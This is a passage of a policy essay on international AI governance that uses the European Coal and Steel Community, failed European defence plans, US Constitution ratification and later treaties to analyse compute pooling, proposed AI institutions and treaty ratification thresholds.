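The Schuman Plan, which Jean Monnet's staff drafted in the spring of 1950, began with the materials needed for war. No country could equip a modern army without steel or make much steel without coke, and the steel mills of eastern France needed coke from the Ruhr. In his declaration, Schuman promised to make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". He also wrote privately to Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, that rearmament always showed first in the output of coal, iron and steel, so a common body would warn each country early if the other began to rearm.

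The High Authority began work in Luxembourg in August 1952, with Monnet as its president. The governments chose eight of its nine members, and those eight chose the ninth. No member could take instructions from a government. The Authority's decisions were binding in full and applied directly to mining and steel companies. Its recommendations set a binding aim but left the method open, and its opinions were not binding.

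| Matter | What the High Authority could do | Main check on it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Tax coal and steel output at up to 1% of its value | Two thirds of the national ministers had to approve a higher rate |
| Competition | Ban cartels, approve or refuse mergers, fine companies | Appeal to the Court of Justice |
| Investment | Lend to companies, and stop them borrowing for projects that would need subsidies | Appeal to the Court of Justice |
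| Prices | Set maximum or minimum prices | Duty to consult the ministers |
| A slump in demand | Declare a "manifest crisis" and set a production quota for each company | The ministers had to agree |

National authorities had to collect the Authority's fines without reopening the case. But the Authority never owned a mine, so in that respect it was much weaker than the Atomic Development Authority that American officials had designed for uranium in 1946. Governments kept control of wages and most trade with the rest of the world.

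The powers in the table did not work equally well in practice. The tax worked from the start, and in 1953 companies began paying it directly to the Authority in Luxembourg. The crisis power failed when the Authority first tried to use it. Cheap oil and imported American coal had left European mines with huge unsold stocks, and in 1959 the Authority asked the ministers to let it set quotas. France, West Germany and Italy refused. In 1980 the European Commission, which had inherited the power with the treaty's wording unchanged, asked for quotas on steel. The large members now wanted quotas, so the governments agreed and kept them until 1988.

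### Why European powers grew

The six states went on to integrate more than coal and steel, and political scientists still disagree about why. Ernst Haas, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), argued that integrating one sector creates pressure to integrate others, a process he called "spillover". A common market in steel achieves little if railways charge extra to carry foreign steel, so steel traders ask for common rules on railways too. Companies, unions and parties also learn to lobby the new central institutions and begin to expect things from them. The West German Social Democrats, for example, voted against the coal and steel treaty in 1952 but for the Treaty of Rome in 1957.

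In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), Andrew Moravcsik argued that national governments drove European integration. He studied five large bargains, from the Treaty of Rome to the Maastricht Treaty, and explained each in three steps. Producers at home shape what a government wants, mostly for economic reasons. Governments then bargain, and those that need a deal least get the best terms. Finally, they delegate powers to a common body so that none of them can easily back out. In the 1950s West German manufacturers wanted export markets and French farmers wanted customers, so the six founding members agreed on a customs union with a common farm policy. Moravcsik found that European officials had rarely changed the outcome, with the Single European Act of 1986 as a partial exception.

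The early record gives some support to both. Haas's account fits railways, where the six governments agreed in 1955 to end the extra charges at borders, but not taxes. In 1953 France and West Germany quarrelled over which country's sales tax should apply to exported steel. The High Authority asked a committee under the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen to decide, and the committee's answer left national taxes as they were.

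The best comparison comes from 1957, when the six signed two treaties on the same day. Monnet had thought a general common market too ambitious and wanted to integrate atomic energy next. The common market, which the Dutch foreign minister Johan Willem Beyen had pressed for, became the core of today's European Union. Monnet's atomic community, Euratom, stayed small. On paper it owns all the special fissile material in its member states except what they use for defence, but France and West Germany kept building their own reactor industries. Powers grew where exporters had something to gain, as Moravcsik would predict. Haas conceded in the 1960s that he had underestimated national leaders such as Charles de Gaulle.

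But some powers grew without a bargain between governments. In 1963 the Court of Justice ruled that individuals could rely on the Treaty of Rome in national courts, although three of the six governments had argued against this. A year later it ruled that European law prevails over national law. Moravcsik studied only the large bargains, so he left out much of what happened between them.

If Haas is right, the founders of an AI authority can start with a narrow field that touches many others, and governments that join should expect to lose more powers than they signed away. If Moravcsik is right, the authority will never go far beyond what its members' industries want, so the first treaty would have to include any power that would cost those industries money, such as the power to stop a profitable training run.

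### The European Defence Community

In September 1950, three months into the Korean War, the United States asked its allies to let West Germany rearm. France did not want a German army, and the following month its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European one instead. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty for a European Defence Community on 27 May 1952. Units of about 13,000 men would each be of one nationality, larger formations would mix nationalities, and all troops would wear the same uniform. A Commissariat of nine members would run a common budget and buy the weapons. No one could make arms without its licence, a rule that would have covered French work on an atomic bomb.

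The treaty for a European army left open who would decide when it fought. The governments therefore had a group of parliamentarians draft a constitution for a European Political Community, with a two-chamber parliament and an executive. The draft was ready by March 1953. Pooling defence, unlike pooling coal and steel, meant building most of a federal government. Both plans failed when the French parliament rejected the army in August 1954.

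Governments signed the defence treaty eleven weeks before the High Authority began work, so no habit of cooperation in coal and steel could yet have spilled over into other areas. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether Europe tried to move from economics to security too early, though people usually take it as proof that it did. It does show that a common army requires much more of governments than a common market in steel.

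West Germany rearmed without the European Defence Community, joining NATO in 1955 after promising not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. This specific prohibition gave France much of the reassurance it wanted and required far less common government than the Defence Community would have. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict only the most dangerous AI. But frontier AI is both a commercial product and a military asset, so countries cannot pool the economic part first and leave security for later.

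### Subsidiarity

The European Union uses a test called subsidiarity to decide which level of government should act. The Union should act only if its member states cannot achieve the aim well enough on their own and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. The idea comes from Catholic social teaching, and the Maastricht Treaty made it a general rule of European law. It applies only where the Union shares a power with its members, so it limits how the Union uses powers it already has.

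The EU's enforcement of subsidiarity is weak. If a third of the votes in national parliaments object to a proposal within eight weeks, the Commission must reconsider it, but parliaments reached that threshold only three times between 2012 and 2016. In the rule's first three decades, the Court of Justice annulled no law solely for breaching it. Subsidiarity works better as a question for people drafting a treaty than as a protection once the treaty is in force.

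Members of an international AI institution could leave most decisions about AI to national governments. A country can decide for itself whether schools may use chatbots or how hospitals test diagnostic software. The training of dangerous models is different. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that people in one country can use or misuse a system from another, and that accidents may have effects across borders, so a country's rules may fail even within its own territory.

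### What would be the coal and steel of AI

Proposals usually have members hand over powers over compute. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes basing most frontier AI governance on compute, through domestic regulation, an inspection agency, a treaty on the spread of chips, and a partnership led by the United States. The partnership would begin with a pilot, receive more funding as it produced results, absorb the remaining projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that compute suits this purpose because frontier training needs "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" and a steady supply of the best chips.

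The six founding members of the European Coal and Steel Community could pool coal and steel because they produced most of their own. The countries that might pool compute today have little of it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the United States had computing capacity equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, nearly fourteen times the 79,000 held by the other six G7 members combined. The paper also acknowledges that even the capacity Europe plans to build assumes continued access to hardware sold by American companies.

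A tank also needed about as much steel in 1960 as in 1950, but Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Suppose a treaty put every training run above 10²⁶ operations, the size Belfield gives for the largest runs, under common control. On those estimates, an equally capable model would need only 10²⁵ operations two years later and 10²⁴ after four, and the treaty would cover neither. The early warning Schuman hoped for is harder to get as well, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions.

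In other ways compute is easier to pool than coal. Western Europe had hundreds of pits, while a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips, so a common authority would have very few places to watch. There is also more to gain from pooling compute, because ten countries can all use a model they trained together, whereas two countries cannot burn the same tonne of coke. As Abecassis and colleagues explain, the cost of running a model grows with the number of users but the cost of training it does not, so sharing the training bill saves every member money.

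### What the AI proposals would transfer

In an early paper, Ho and colleagues set out eight functions an international AI body might perform, from safety research to control of inputs such as chips, and four possible institutions to perform them. Later proposals would require much more of governments. The table orders them roughly by how much authority, rather than money, governments would give up.

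| Proposal | What governments would hand over | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Expert commission (Ho and colleagues) | Nothing binding | All rule-making |
| Standards organisation (Ho and colleagues) | Some standard-setting, possibly inspection | The decision to adopt and enforce the standards |
| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Money, computing time, data | Their own AI companies and laws |
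| CERN for AI (Centre for Future Generations) | Money, on a larger scale | Control of the laboratory, through a board of member states |
| Limits on AI that does AI research (MacAskill) | Authority over one dangerous kind of large training run | All other AI development |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Authority over frontier training in general | Regulation of how people use AI |

Governments have found the powers at the top of the table easiest to hand over. In 2023 Ho and colleagues listed bodies working on scientific consensus and technical standards, but none monitoring compliance. The only controls on inputs were American, Japanese and Dutch limits on exports to China, which are national measures rather than a common power. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on AI, which is close to the expert commission that Ho and colleagues described. Carnegie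 Endowment (2026) suggests that democracies add common standards for transparency and incident reporting. Such bodies can warn governments that a model is dangerous but cannot stop anyone from training it.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too small to stay at the frontier alone. They project that a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from half a billion in 2025, and that the computer to run it will cost over $20 billion. The memo leaves most constitutional questions, including who may use the finished models, to the founding members. Its most hopeful statistic is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left long ago for American companies.

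Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution set up under an existing provision of European law for joint research bodies. It would admit trusted outsiders such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and spend €30–35 billion in its first three years. Programme directors would fund outside teams to do some of the work, as at DARPA, the American defence research agency. The rest would be done in-house, where security is easier to manage. Public AI (2025) instead proposes a laboratory modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker, and owned jointly by governments and companies.

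Under all three plans, members would hand over resources but very little authority. A member could still let a domestic company train any model it liked, and the plans would not bind American or Chinese laboratories at all. That isn't a problem if the aim is to avoid depending on foreign models, but the plans would do little to slow a race and might add another competitor.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) guesses that a coalition of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years, more than half of it for some three million advanced chips. Leicht wrote the essay after the US government, by Leicht's account, used export controls to shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model, and cut off allies with little thought for them. The United States would have strong reason to buy off members one at a time, so each would have to irrevocably commit most of its money, talent and data centres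 in advance. Leicht expects some readers to treat this as a plan and others as proof that the idea can't work. Either way, pooling resources on this scale would involve a real loss of sovereignty, even if no treaty transferred a legal power.

Intelsat for AGI would go furthest, because it would ban frontier training outside the project. The High Authority gave orders to companies it did not employ. This project would hire companies, paying for training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, and each member government would have to enforce the ban on everyone else. The ban's scope is unclear. Forethought's summary applies it to all frontier training outside the project, while the detailed version applies it only to training frontier models for AI research and development. A company with a new model for designing drugs would have to join the project or give up under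 the first version, but could carry on under the second.

William MacAskill argues for the narrow version in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. The common project would control a training run only if it was both very large and aimed at AI that could automate AI research or chip design, or produce something catastrophic such as engineered pathogens. Governments would meanwhile use grants, prizes and purchase guarantees to speed up helpful systems, such as those that forecast events or help countries find agreements. He reasons that AI research is the capability that could set off an intelligence explosion, and that companies and countries would resist less if they could still profit from other kinds of AI.

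MacAskill offers two ways to enforce this. Companies could need a permit for every large training run, which is safer, or they could train freely but break the law if the resulting model meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. He thinks either could work without a precise definition, just as laws against fraud work without listing every kind, because only a handful of companies can afford such runs and inspectors could be placed inside them. A reader asked where the line would fall, and it is hard to see an answer. Leicht notes that leading developers already use large amounts of compute on their own coding agents to speed up research. A model that is good at programming is good at much of AI research, so the ban would either cover the industry's main product or leave a large loophole. West Germany's 1954 promise not to build atomic bombs was easier to keep because ordinary commercial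 work doesn't produce them by accident.

### Europe's plans in 2026

In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said she had proposed a "CERN of AI". The plans that followed were mostly for computing capacity. On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened a call for seven AI "gigafactories", large data centres for training models. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the number of sites has risen from the five first planned, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. Abecassis and colleagues had expected each of those five to have more than 100,000 chips by 2027, which now looks optimistic.

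The total is close to what the Centre for Future Generations wanted for a single laboratory, but it will pay for gigafactories that the European Commission describes as "private-led". According to EuroHPC JU, the European supercomputing body that runs the tender, each host government makes its own commitment to the site on its territory, even when a gigafactory spans several countries. The governments share a subsidy programme, but none has given a common body any say over what the gigafactories train.

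In October the Commission added a science scheme called RAISE. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) describes it as a set of pledges from companies and foundations, including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind, to give researchers access to models, computing time and data.

The closest thing to a common laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative, announced on 2 December. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission as founders. Private partners promised €800 million over five years for a non-profit laboratory, and governments will contribute time on public computers, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI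 frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the opening in the second quarter of 2027. This initial funding is about a thirtieth of the Centre for Future Generations' budget and about 0.2 per cent of Leicht's.

Hoos and Irgens, who lead Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, had already accused the Commission of "playing with words". (Holger Hoos also signed the bridge-power blueprint.) They list six features that made CERN succeed. Its members founded it by international treaty. It takes only public money and answers to no company or single government. Each member sends both a scientist and a political delegate to its council. Its funding is large and lasts for decades. The work happens in one place. Researchers from all over Europe come for a time and take what they learn home. The gigafactories lack most of these features. The new laboratory comes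 closer, since seven governments back it, but it relies on private money pledged for only five years.

Hoos and Irgens are right about the label, but a faithful copy of CERN may not suit frontier AI. CERN's founding convention keeps the organisation out of military work and requires it to publish its results, which is a large part of why twelve governments could agree on it so soon after the war. A frontier AI laboratory could promise neither, because armies want its models and publishing the weights would hand them to everyone. CERN also has no authority over physics outside its own site. If Europe built what Hoos and Irgens ask for, it would have a better-funded and more independent laboratory, but every government would still be free to let its companies train what they liked.

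## Ratification rules and members who hold out

A founding text gives a common body no powers until enough members ratify it. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress never got all thirteen state legislatures to approve an amendment.

In February 1781 Congress asked for the power to charge a 5 per cent duty on imports to pay its war debts. Nearly all the states had agreed by the autumn of 1782, when Rhode Island's lower house rejected the request by 53 votes to none. Rhode Island, which had less than 2 per cent of the American population, depended on trade and wanted to keep the revenue from its ports. Virginia then withdrew its own consent.

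Congress tried again in 1783 with a duty that state-appointed officers would collect for 25 years. This time New York held out. It already charged its own import duty, which consumers in New Jersey and Connecticut helped to pay, and in 1786 its legislature accepted the federal duty only on terms that would have kept the collectors under state control. Congress rejected the terms and asked Governor George Clinton to call the legislature back into session, but he refused.

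The Philadelphia delegates proposed ratification thresholds ranging from seven states to all thirteen. They settled on nine, the number the Articles of Confederation already required for major decisions such as war. Under Article VII, ratification by nine state conventions would establish the Constitution "between the States so ratifying the Same". Those states could go ahead without a state that refused, but they could not bind it.

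### The states decide, 1787 to 1790

| State | Date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | December 1787 | 30 | 0 |
| Pennsylvania | December 1787 | 46 | 23 |
| New Jersey | December 1787 | 38 | 0 |
| Georgia | January 1788 | 26 | 0 |
| Connecticut | January 1788 | 128 | 40 |
| Massachusetts | February 1788 | 187 | 168 |
| Maryland | April 1788 | 63 | 11 |
| South Carolina | May 1788 | 149 | 73 |
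| New Hampshire | June 1788 | 57 | 47 |
| Virginia | June 1788 | 89 | 79 |
| New York | July 1788 | 30 | 27 |
| North Carolina | November 1789 | 194 | 77 |
| Rhode Island | May 1790 | 34 | 32 |

The easy states ratified first. Delaware and New Jersey had won their equal vote in the Senate, and Georgia wanted help against the Creek nation. Ratification was first in real danger in Massachusetts, where many delegates came from towns that had supported Shays's Rebellion. The Constitution's supporters offered a bargain, which Governor John Hancock presented as his own. The convention would ratify without conditions and recommend nine amendments to the new Congress. The Constitution passed, but it would have failed if ten delegates had switched sides. All the states that ratified later in 1788, except Maryland, also recommended amendments.

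New Hampshire's convention met in February 1788, and the Constitution's supporters adjourned it when they saw they would lose. The convention met again in June and gave the Constitution its ninth ratification. The Constitution was then legally in force without Virginia, New York, North Carolina and Rhode Island, which together held about 40 per cent of the population by the 1790 census. Without New York, the union would have had a damaging gap in its territory, so reaching the nine-state threshold did not settle the matter on its own.

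As more states ratified the US Constitution, the choice facing the remaining states changed. Opponents of the Constitution had won about two thirds of the seats in New York's convention, but by the time it voted, ten states had ratified, and New Yorkers were choosing between joining the union and staying outside it. Some delegates wanted to ratify while keeping a right to leave if the amendments they wanted were never adopted. Madison told Hamilton that this would not count as ratification, and the convention dropped the idea.

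North Carolina's first convention, in August 1788, declined to ratify the US Constitution until it had a bill of rights. Rhode Island put the text to its town meetings instead of calling a convention, and they rejected it by 2,708 votes to 237 after most supporters stayed away. The new federal government began without either state. At first, Congress exempted their ships for some months from the duties on foreign vessels. It also sent twelve amendments to the states in September 1789, and North Carolina joined two months later. Rhode Island still held out, so in May 1790 the US Senate passed a bill to cut off its trade and demand payment of its share of the old debts. Merchants in Providence talked of taking their town out of the state. Eleven days after the Senate acted, Rhode Island ratified by a margin of two votes.

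### The arithmetic of thresholds

Suppose each of thirteen states ratifies with probability 0.9 and none influences another. The chance that all of them ratify is 0.9 multiplied by itself thirteen times, or about 25 per cent. A rule of nine out of thirteen allows up to four refusals, so its chance is the sum of five cases:

| Refusals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25.4% | 36.7% | 24.5% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 99.4% |

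In a union of 27 states, the present size of the European Union, if each state independently had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify is only about 6 per cent. For an even chance of unanimity, each state would have to be about 97.5 per cent likely to ratify.

Real ratifications are not independent. A simple model adds a political climate that affects every state at once. Suppose the climate is good three times in four, and each state then ratifies with probability 0.98. Otherwise the climate is bad and the probability drops to 0.66. Each state's overall chance is still 0.9, but unanimity among thirteen now succeeds about 58 per cent of the time, and nine of thirteen about 88 per cent. Because refusals cluster in the bad climate, a single refusal blocks unanimity less often, but the lower threshold fails more often. If every state always decided the same way,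 both rules would succeed 90 per cent of the time.

States also react to one another's decisions. Under unanimity, the last state to decide can block the agreement and so demand concessions, which means its chance of ratifying may fall as the others sign up. Under Article VII, a late state had less bargaining power with each new ratification and became more isolated if it stayed out. A threshold can therefore reduce the number of refusals, as well as letting the agreement take effect despite a few. This depends on outsiders losing something, as Rhode Island's merchants would have. Where outsiders benefit anyway, as with cleaner air, each state has a reason to let the others ratify first.

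### Taking effect without the parties that matter

A low threshold can also bring a treaty into force without members it needs. The Covenant of the League of Nations was part of the peace treaty with Germany, which could take effect without the United States because it required ratification only by Germany and three of the five principal Allied powers.

For the United States to join the League of Nations, two thirds of the Senate had to approve the treaty. Van der Merwe and Hadshar note that President Wilson had sought a mandate in the 1918 midterm elections, and his party lost both chambers. The Republican leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, attached reservations to the treaty. Under the most important one, the United States would have no duty to defend other League members unless Congress approved. Wilson told Democrats to vote against the amended text. In March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 in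 favor, seven votes short of two thirds, and 23 of the 35 opponents were Democrats. If seven of those Democrats had ignored Wilson and voted for the treaty, the United States could have joined.

The League of Nations had been running for two months when the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles for the last time in March 1920, which kept the United States out. Its absence weakened the League in 1935, when members imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia but hesitated to ban oil, partly because American companies could have kept selling it. Britain and France were also reluctant to provoke Mussolini, so the League might not have banned oil even with the United States as a member.

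The UN Charter removed this risk by naming states that had to ratify it. It could take effect only after China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had ratified, along with a majority of the other signatories, which meant 24 of 46 once Poland had signed. If each state had ratified with an independent probability of 0.9, there would have been a 59 per cent chance of all five named powers ratifying, and a majority of the others would almost certainly have done so. Naming a state gives it a veto over the founding, and at these odds each additional name cuts the remaining chance of success by about a tenth.

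American officials most feared rejection by the Senate, and they worked to prevent it long before the vote. They gave leading Republicans a part in drafting the UN Charter, and they had the support of two resolutions, one from each chamber of Congress, that had endorsed an international organisation in principle in the autumn of 1943. Senators were therefore voting on something they had already asked for, and in July 1945 they approved the Charter by 89 to 2.

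The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 took the same method much further. It cannot take effect until 44 listed states have ratified it, all of which had taken part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Several nuclear powers did not want a ban that left out India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected to a clause that named it and put pressure on it, blocked the text in the negotiating conference, and has never signed. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Since Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 required ratifications have been missing.

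If 44 states each independently have a 90 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them will is about 1 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it is only about 64 per cent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has done some good before entering into force, because its preparatory commission built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and in the 25 years after India and Pakistan's 1998 tests only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. But the treaty's on-site inspections, which anyone who suspected a hidden test would want most, cannot begin until it is in force.

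### European treaties under unanimity

All six signatories had to ratify the European Defence Community, the common army that France had proposed. West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had done so by August 1954, when the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to drop the subject without debating the treaty's substance. A threshold of five out of six would not have helped, because the army was meant to reassure France about German soldiers and had no purpose without France.

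The European constitution signed in 2004 better illustrates the risk of requiring unanimity. All 25 members of the Union at the time had to ratify it. Spanish voters approved it in February 2005, but about 55 per cent of French voters rejected it on 29 May and about 62 per cent of Dutch voters did so three days later. Governments had foreseen trouble, but had agreed only that their leaders would discuss the matter if four fifths of members ratified and the rest had difficulties.

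Most of the proposed European Constitution survived in the Treaty of Lisbon, which was signed in 2007 and left out the word "constitution" and the articles on a flag and an anthem. France and the Netherlands ratified the treaty in parliament. Ireland, with about 1 per cent of the Union's population, was the only member to hold a referendum, and its voters rejected the treaty in June 2008. After the other governments offered guarantees on matters such as neutrality and tax, 67 per cent voted yes in a second referendum in October 2009.

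Second attempts explain how the European Union passes treaties that would probably fail if each state had only one chance to ratify. If each of 27 states has a 0.9 chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is 6 per cent. If a state that refuses can try again with the same chance, it ends up ratifying 99 per cent of the time, and the chance of unanimity rises to 76 per cent. But this takes time. Five years passed between the signing of the European constitution and the day the Treaty of Lisbon took effect, and critics in France and Ireland still regard the result as a way round the voters.

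European governments abandoned unanimity for the Fiscal Compact of 2012, which committed its members to balanced budgets. Britain had refused to change the European Union's treaties in December 2011, so 25 of the Union's 27 members signed a separate one. It would take effect once 12 of the 17 countries that used the euro had ratified it, and would bind only states that ratified. Finland became the twelfth in December 2012. No particular country had to ratify, so the compact could legally have taken effect without Germany, though that was unlikely because Germany had pressed for it.

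Ireland voted on this treaty too, in May 2012, and approved it at the first attempt with 60 per cent in favour. Voters knew that the compact would go ahead without them and that, from the following March, a country outside it could not get new loans from the euro area's rescue fund. As in New York in 1788, a refusal would mainly have hurt the state that refused. (Ireland was also living on emergency loans at the time, which would have concentrated minds under any rule.)

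### Which states an AI treaty would have to name

The test from 1954 is whether a treaty would still be worth having without a given state. A treaty that limits the training of powerful AI would not be worth having without the United States or without China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. All four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

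The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, on which the chip supply depends, are a harder case. If one of them stayed out, a country that wanted to evade the treaty could buy from it, but the treaty would still have some value at first. Taiwan manufactures most of the chips, yet a ratification clause could hardly list it, because China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a way around this in Taiwan's relationship to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party but says it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement that also involves the United States.

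| States that must ratify | Chance at 0.9 each | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 81% | Chip suppliers may stay out |
| Those two, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | 59% | Three more governments can name a price |
| All NATO members and China | 3% | Any small ally can stop the treaty |

The last row uses 33 signatories, the number *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes for a treaty capping the computation used in training. The paper does not propose that all 33 must ratify before the treaty takes effect, and the low probability in that row is a reason not to require it. A probability of 0.9 is also far too high for the two main powers at present. If each were as likely to refuse as to ratify, the first row would fall to 25 per cent. The list of states that must ratify should therefore be as short as the treaty's purpose allows,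 with chip suppliers brought in afterwards by other means.

A project like Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would need a different list of required ratifiers. It aims to put its members ahead rather than to stop everybody, so China could stay out. The United States would have to join, and probably the Netherlands, but a clause requiring all nine founders to ratify would let New Zealand hold up the project.

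The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 made the participation of important countries necessary without naming them. It needed 55 ratifications, including industrial countries that accounted for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could take effect only if Russia ratified it, which Russia did in late 2004 after being courted by the European Union. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold for computing capacity. In the 2025 dataset of Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, the United States has about 75 per cent of capacity and China about 15. With those shares, all countries except China would together reach 85 per cent, so only a higher threshold would guarantee China's participation. A threshold above 90 per cent would also give smaller holders a veto. The threshold would therefore have to fall within a five-point range, which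 would shift with every large order of chips.

In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, Guerreschi and Roberto Savio propose an assembly that would go ahead without the United States or China. Its AI charter would become binding once 65 per cent of the participating states had ratified it. The two superpowers could join at any time, perhaps with somewhat more voting power than others. If only the seven states suggested as a starting group took part, five ratifications would be enough, and none of those five would need to have an AI industry. Guerreschi and Savio think such a charter would still strengthen its members' bargaining position with the superpowers on trade and safety regulation. They may be right, but the Annapolis meeting they want to copy included, from the start, three of the most powerful states: Virginia, Pennsylvania and New York.

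### Entry into force in the published drafts

The fullest published draft of an AI treaty, by Scher and colleagues, has no entry-into-force clause. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers all fifteen articles, and none sets the number of states that must ratify. The omission is understandable in a model text, but several provisions depend on the date of entry into force. A review conference would meet three years after that date. More important, the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations would start when the treaty enters into force. Any further training of a model that already existed on that date would count as "post-training", with a stricter limit of 10²³ operations.

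A company could therefore lawfully train a model of any size the day before the treaty took effect, and the limit would apply only to later work on it. The longer ratification took, the more reason every developer would have to hurry. Philadelphia's delegates did not face this problem, since a state could gain little by rushing to do something before the Constitution banned it. (The slave trade is the exception, and there the Constitution itself gave traders twenty years.)

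If a treaty doesn't specify when it takes effect and the negotiating states haven't agreed on a rule, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires all of them to consent to be bound before it does. This default would do little harm if the United States and China negotiated alone, as Scher and colleagues envisage. Their draft gives those two countries the only initial seats on its governing council, and other states would join later.

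The lack of an entry-into-force article would matter much more for *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated version of the same plan on the website If Anyone Builds It. This version has a fifteen-seat council, with ten seats filled by election, and a conference in which every party has one vote, so it would probably be negotiated by a large group of governments. Without an entry-into-force article, any one of them could block the treaty by refusing to ratify it, as Rhode Island blocked the proposed federal import duty in 1782. The draft also gives each party 120 days from entry into force to locate its large clusters of AI chips and move them to monitored sites, so a delay in ratification would leave the chips where they were.

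Governments could apply the most urgent limits provisionally from the day of signing. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed most world trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. The United States joined the General Agreement without a Senate vote, and it joined Intelsat in 1964 through an executive agreement that took effect on signature. An AI agreement made this way would not need the Senate's consent, which Wilson failed to win for joining the League of Nations, but a president can usually abandon such a commitment as easily as a predecessor made it.

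The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs few ratifications and doesn't require any particular country to ratify. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, three of them from Council members, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and mostly asks governments to carry out general principles through their own laws. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories. Only the European Union had ratified, in May 2026, and it counts towards the five but is not a Council member. Ratification by Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay could therefore bring the convention into force without the United States, Britain, Canada or Japan, which have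 all signed it.

China is not on that list and has sponsored its own treaty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the signatories, but not the United States. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation's stated purpose is cooperation and help for poorer countries, which does not require American consent. A treaty limiting training would require it, and the United States and China, the two countries such a treaty must name,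 have so far signed different texts.

### Holdouts once a treaty is in force

Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China agreed, nearly all other countries would follow, drawn by security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure or pushed by sanctions. Under the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, states outside the treaty could not own or operate the chips that might lead to superintelligence, much as Congress used trade to press holdouts in 1790. In a separate post, MIRI answers the objection that other countries would carry on regardless by arguing that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing would not need every state to join.

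An embargo should work on a country that has few chips and wants more, but it would affect a country with a stockpile only as its hardware aged. Once the leading countries stop at a fixed limit, a holdout also has more to gain by continuing, because it could end up alone at the frontier. Rhode Island could not hope to gain anything comparable by holding out. Finke considers a non-signatory that has been well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members might have little more than that to win the holdout over, cut off its supplies or release themselves from the limit.

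## Why members keep or break the bargain

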